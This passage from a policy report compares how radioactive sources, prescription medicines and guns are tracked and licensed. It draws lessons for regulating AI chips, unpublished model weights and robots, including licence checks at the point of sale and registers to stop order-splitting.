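GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 material, because sellers would have had to check the licence with the regulator. The NRC takes that decision as agreement that the stronger controls work. The decision is some evidence that they do, but these investigations did not test them. The controls also would not stop a thief who already works for a licensed holder. In April 2019, police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three radioactive devices from his employer and, according to a court filing, meant to release the material at a shopping mall.

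### Why the NRC has not closed the gap

GAO recommended in 2016 that every seller of category 3 radioactive material be required to check the buyer's licence with the regulator, but sellers still don't have to. The NRC's staff drafted a rule, but the commissioners split two to two, and the NRC abandoned it (*Radioactive Source Security and Accountability*, 2024). An earlier proposal to include category 3 in the tracking system had failed by the same vote in 2009. As of March 2026, GAO had found no further action on the licence check. Codes that would make a paper licence harder to forge were also late and were expected to be finished in early 2027.

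The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) disagree mostly about which harms to count. The NRC considers immediate deaths and injuries from radiation, which a bomb made with category 3 material would be unlikely to cause. GAO also counts evacuations, panic and cleanup. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity of caesium and cost $156 million. GAO has the better case, because a phone call to check the buyer's licence before each sale would cost little compared with a single accident on that scale.

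In May 2026, the NRC proposed lighter control of some weaker radioactive sources. Users of portable gauges and some other equipment could register, pay a fee and certify that they understood the rules, instead of applying for an individual licence (NRC, 2026). The machines that GAO's investigators ordered in 2007 appear to have been gauges of this kind. The change would save honest builders much paperwork, but it would make the check at the point of sale more important.

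An AI regulator would face the same choice about where to set its threshold, and buyers could split their orders to stay below it. ControlAI's proposed limit for data centres is equal to about 100 H100 chips, so a company could buy 60 from each of two sellers without either noticing a problem. To prevent this, the regulator would have to approve a sale only if:

chips already held + chips ordered ≤ limit on the buyer's licence

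One of the suppliers in the 2007 test compared each order with the limit on the customer's licence, but it could not see what the customer had ordered from other suppliers, and the limit it was reading had been altered. NRC officials told GAO that radioactive licences are too complicated for a computer to do the whole comparison. The comparison should be easier for chips, since a regulator can add up their computing speeds.

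### Fourteen years to trace a packet of pills

Medicines show what happens when a tracing scheme has to include nearly everyone in a large industry. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act became law in November 2013 and gave companies ten years to build a system that could follow each package of prescription medicine from the maker to the pharmacy. It came in stages:

| Requirement | Original date | What happened |
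|---|---|---|
| Pass on the history of each batch | January 2015, or July 2015 for pharmacies | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) waited until May 2015 to enforce it, and until March 2016 for pharmacies |
| Print a unique code on each package | November 2017 for makers | The FDA waited until November 2018 |
| Exchange electronic records for each package | November 2023 | Makers had until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025 and larger pharmacies until November 2025. Small pharmacies have until November 2027 |

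Each maker could print the codes in its own factory, but the last stage was harder because thousands of companies had to exchange matching data about billions of packages. If a wholesaler receives 100,000 packages in a day and the data for 1% of them are missing or wrong, it has 1,000 packages of probably genuine medicine that it can't readily sell. Small errors like these, repeated across the country, could have left patients without their drugs.

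The FDA therefore gave the industry an extra year from November 2023 to comply, as Packaging World's *FDA Extends Enhanced Drug Distribution Security Requirements Deadline* reported. When that year ended, the FDA granted further exemptions so that companies could fix data problems without interrupting supplies.

Small pharmacies have had the most trouble. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) attributes this to a lack of money, staff and computer systems for exchanging the data. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* defines a small pharmacy as one whose owner has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians. The agency was still surveying these businesses in September 2026 to find out what they could manage, though it would have been better to do this before setting the deadline.

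Criminals have forged the older paper records. The drug company Gilead said in 2022 that distributors had sold pharmacies more than 85,000 counterfeit bottles of its HIV medicines, with false papers about their origin. Some were genuine bottles refilled with other pills. A unique code on each bottle makes false papers easier to spot, because a pharmacy can check that bottle with the maker, but the code does not show what is inside. Similarly, a robot's identity code does not show whether the owner has replaced its software.

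Since 2019, pharmacies in most EU countries have had to scan each package against a shared database and mark its code as used when they dispense it. This deals with part of the problem, because a second package with the same code sets off an alert. American pharmacies do not have to do this. A chip register could likewise set off an alert if the identifier of a scrapped chip turned up again.

### How chips, weights and robots compare

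How much of this experience carries over to AI depends mainly on five features of the product:

| | Number | Can holders make more? | Visible identity | Makers | Can a seller check the buyer's licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Roughly 400 million in the US | Yes, with parts and tools | Serial number, which an owner can file off | Thousands | In states that license buyers |
| Strong radioactive sources | About 76,000 tracked in the US | No, for nearly all holders | Serial number | Few | Yes, and the seller must |
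| Medicines | Billions of packages a year | Rarely, though criminals make fakes | Code on the package | Hundreds | Yes, for wholesalers and pharmacies |
| AI chips | Millions | No | Serial number, and often a secret key | A handful | Yes, if the law created licences |
| Unpublished weights | A few copies of each model | Yes, in minutes | Hash, until somebody alters the file | Perhaps 15 leading developers | Only when the transfer is authorised |
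| Robots | Over 28,000 humanoids with codes in China | No, but they can swap parts and software | Code on the body | More than 100 in China | Yes, but few robots would justify a licence |

Chips are most like strong radioactive sources. Few companies make them, holders can't copy them, and most of the important buyers are organisations with addresses that inspectors can visit. There are far more chips than sources, but they move in large batches. If sellers shipped four million chips a year in consignments of 400, a regulator would have to confirm about 10,000 licences a year, slightly fewer than the NRC's system handles now. The consignment size is invented, and small resellers would raise the number of licence checks. A chip scheme that began with large consignments could probably start within a few years, as source tracking did, but one that included every shop selling a single server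 would risk the delays that medicine tracking has had.

Only the check on the recipient would work well for unpublished weights. A developer could confirm a cloud company's licence with the regulator before sending a copy, just as the foreign vendor phoned about GAO's forged licence. The annual stock check would not reveal that someone had stolen a copy, because the original would still be there.

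Factories can mark robots as drug companies mark packages, and China's scheme already does much of this. But robots, like guns, may pass between private owners for years after the first sale, so the record will soon be out of date unless sellers have a reason to update it. Car sellers have a reason because they may keep receiving the new owner's parking fines if they don't report the sale to the authorities. A robot register could give sellers the same reason by adopting Belfield's rule for chips, under which the last confirmed holder stays responsible.
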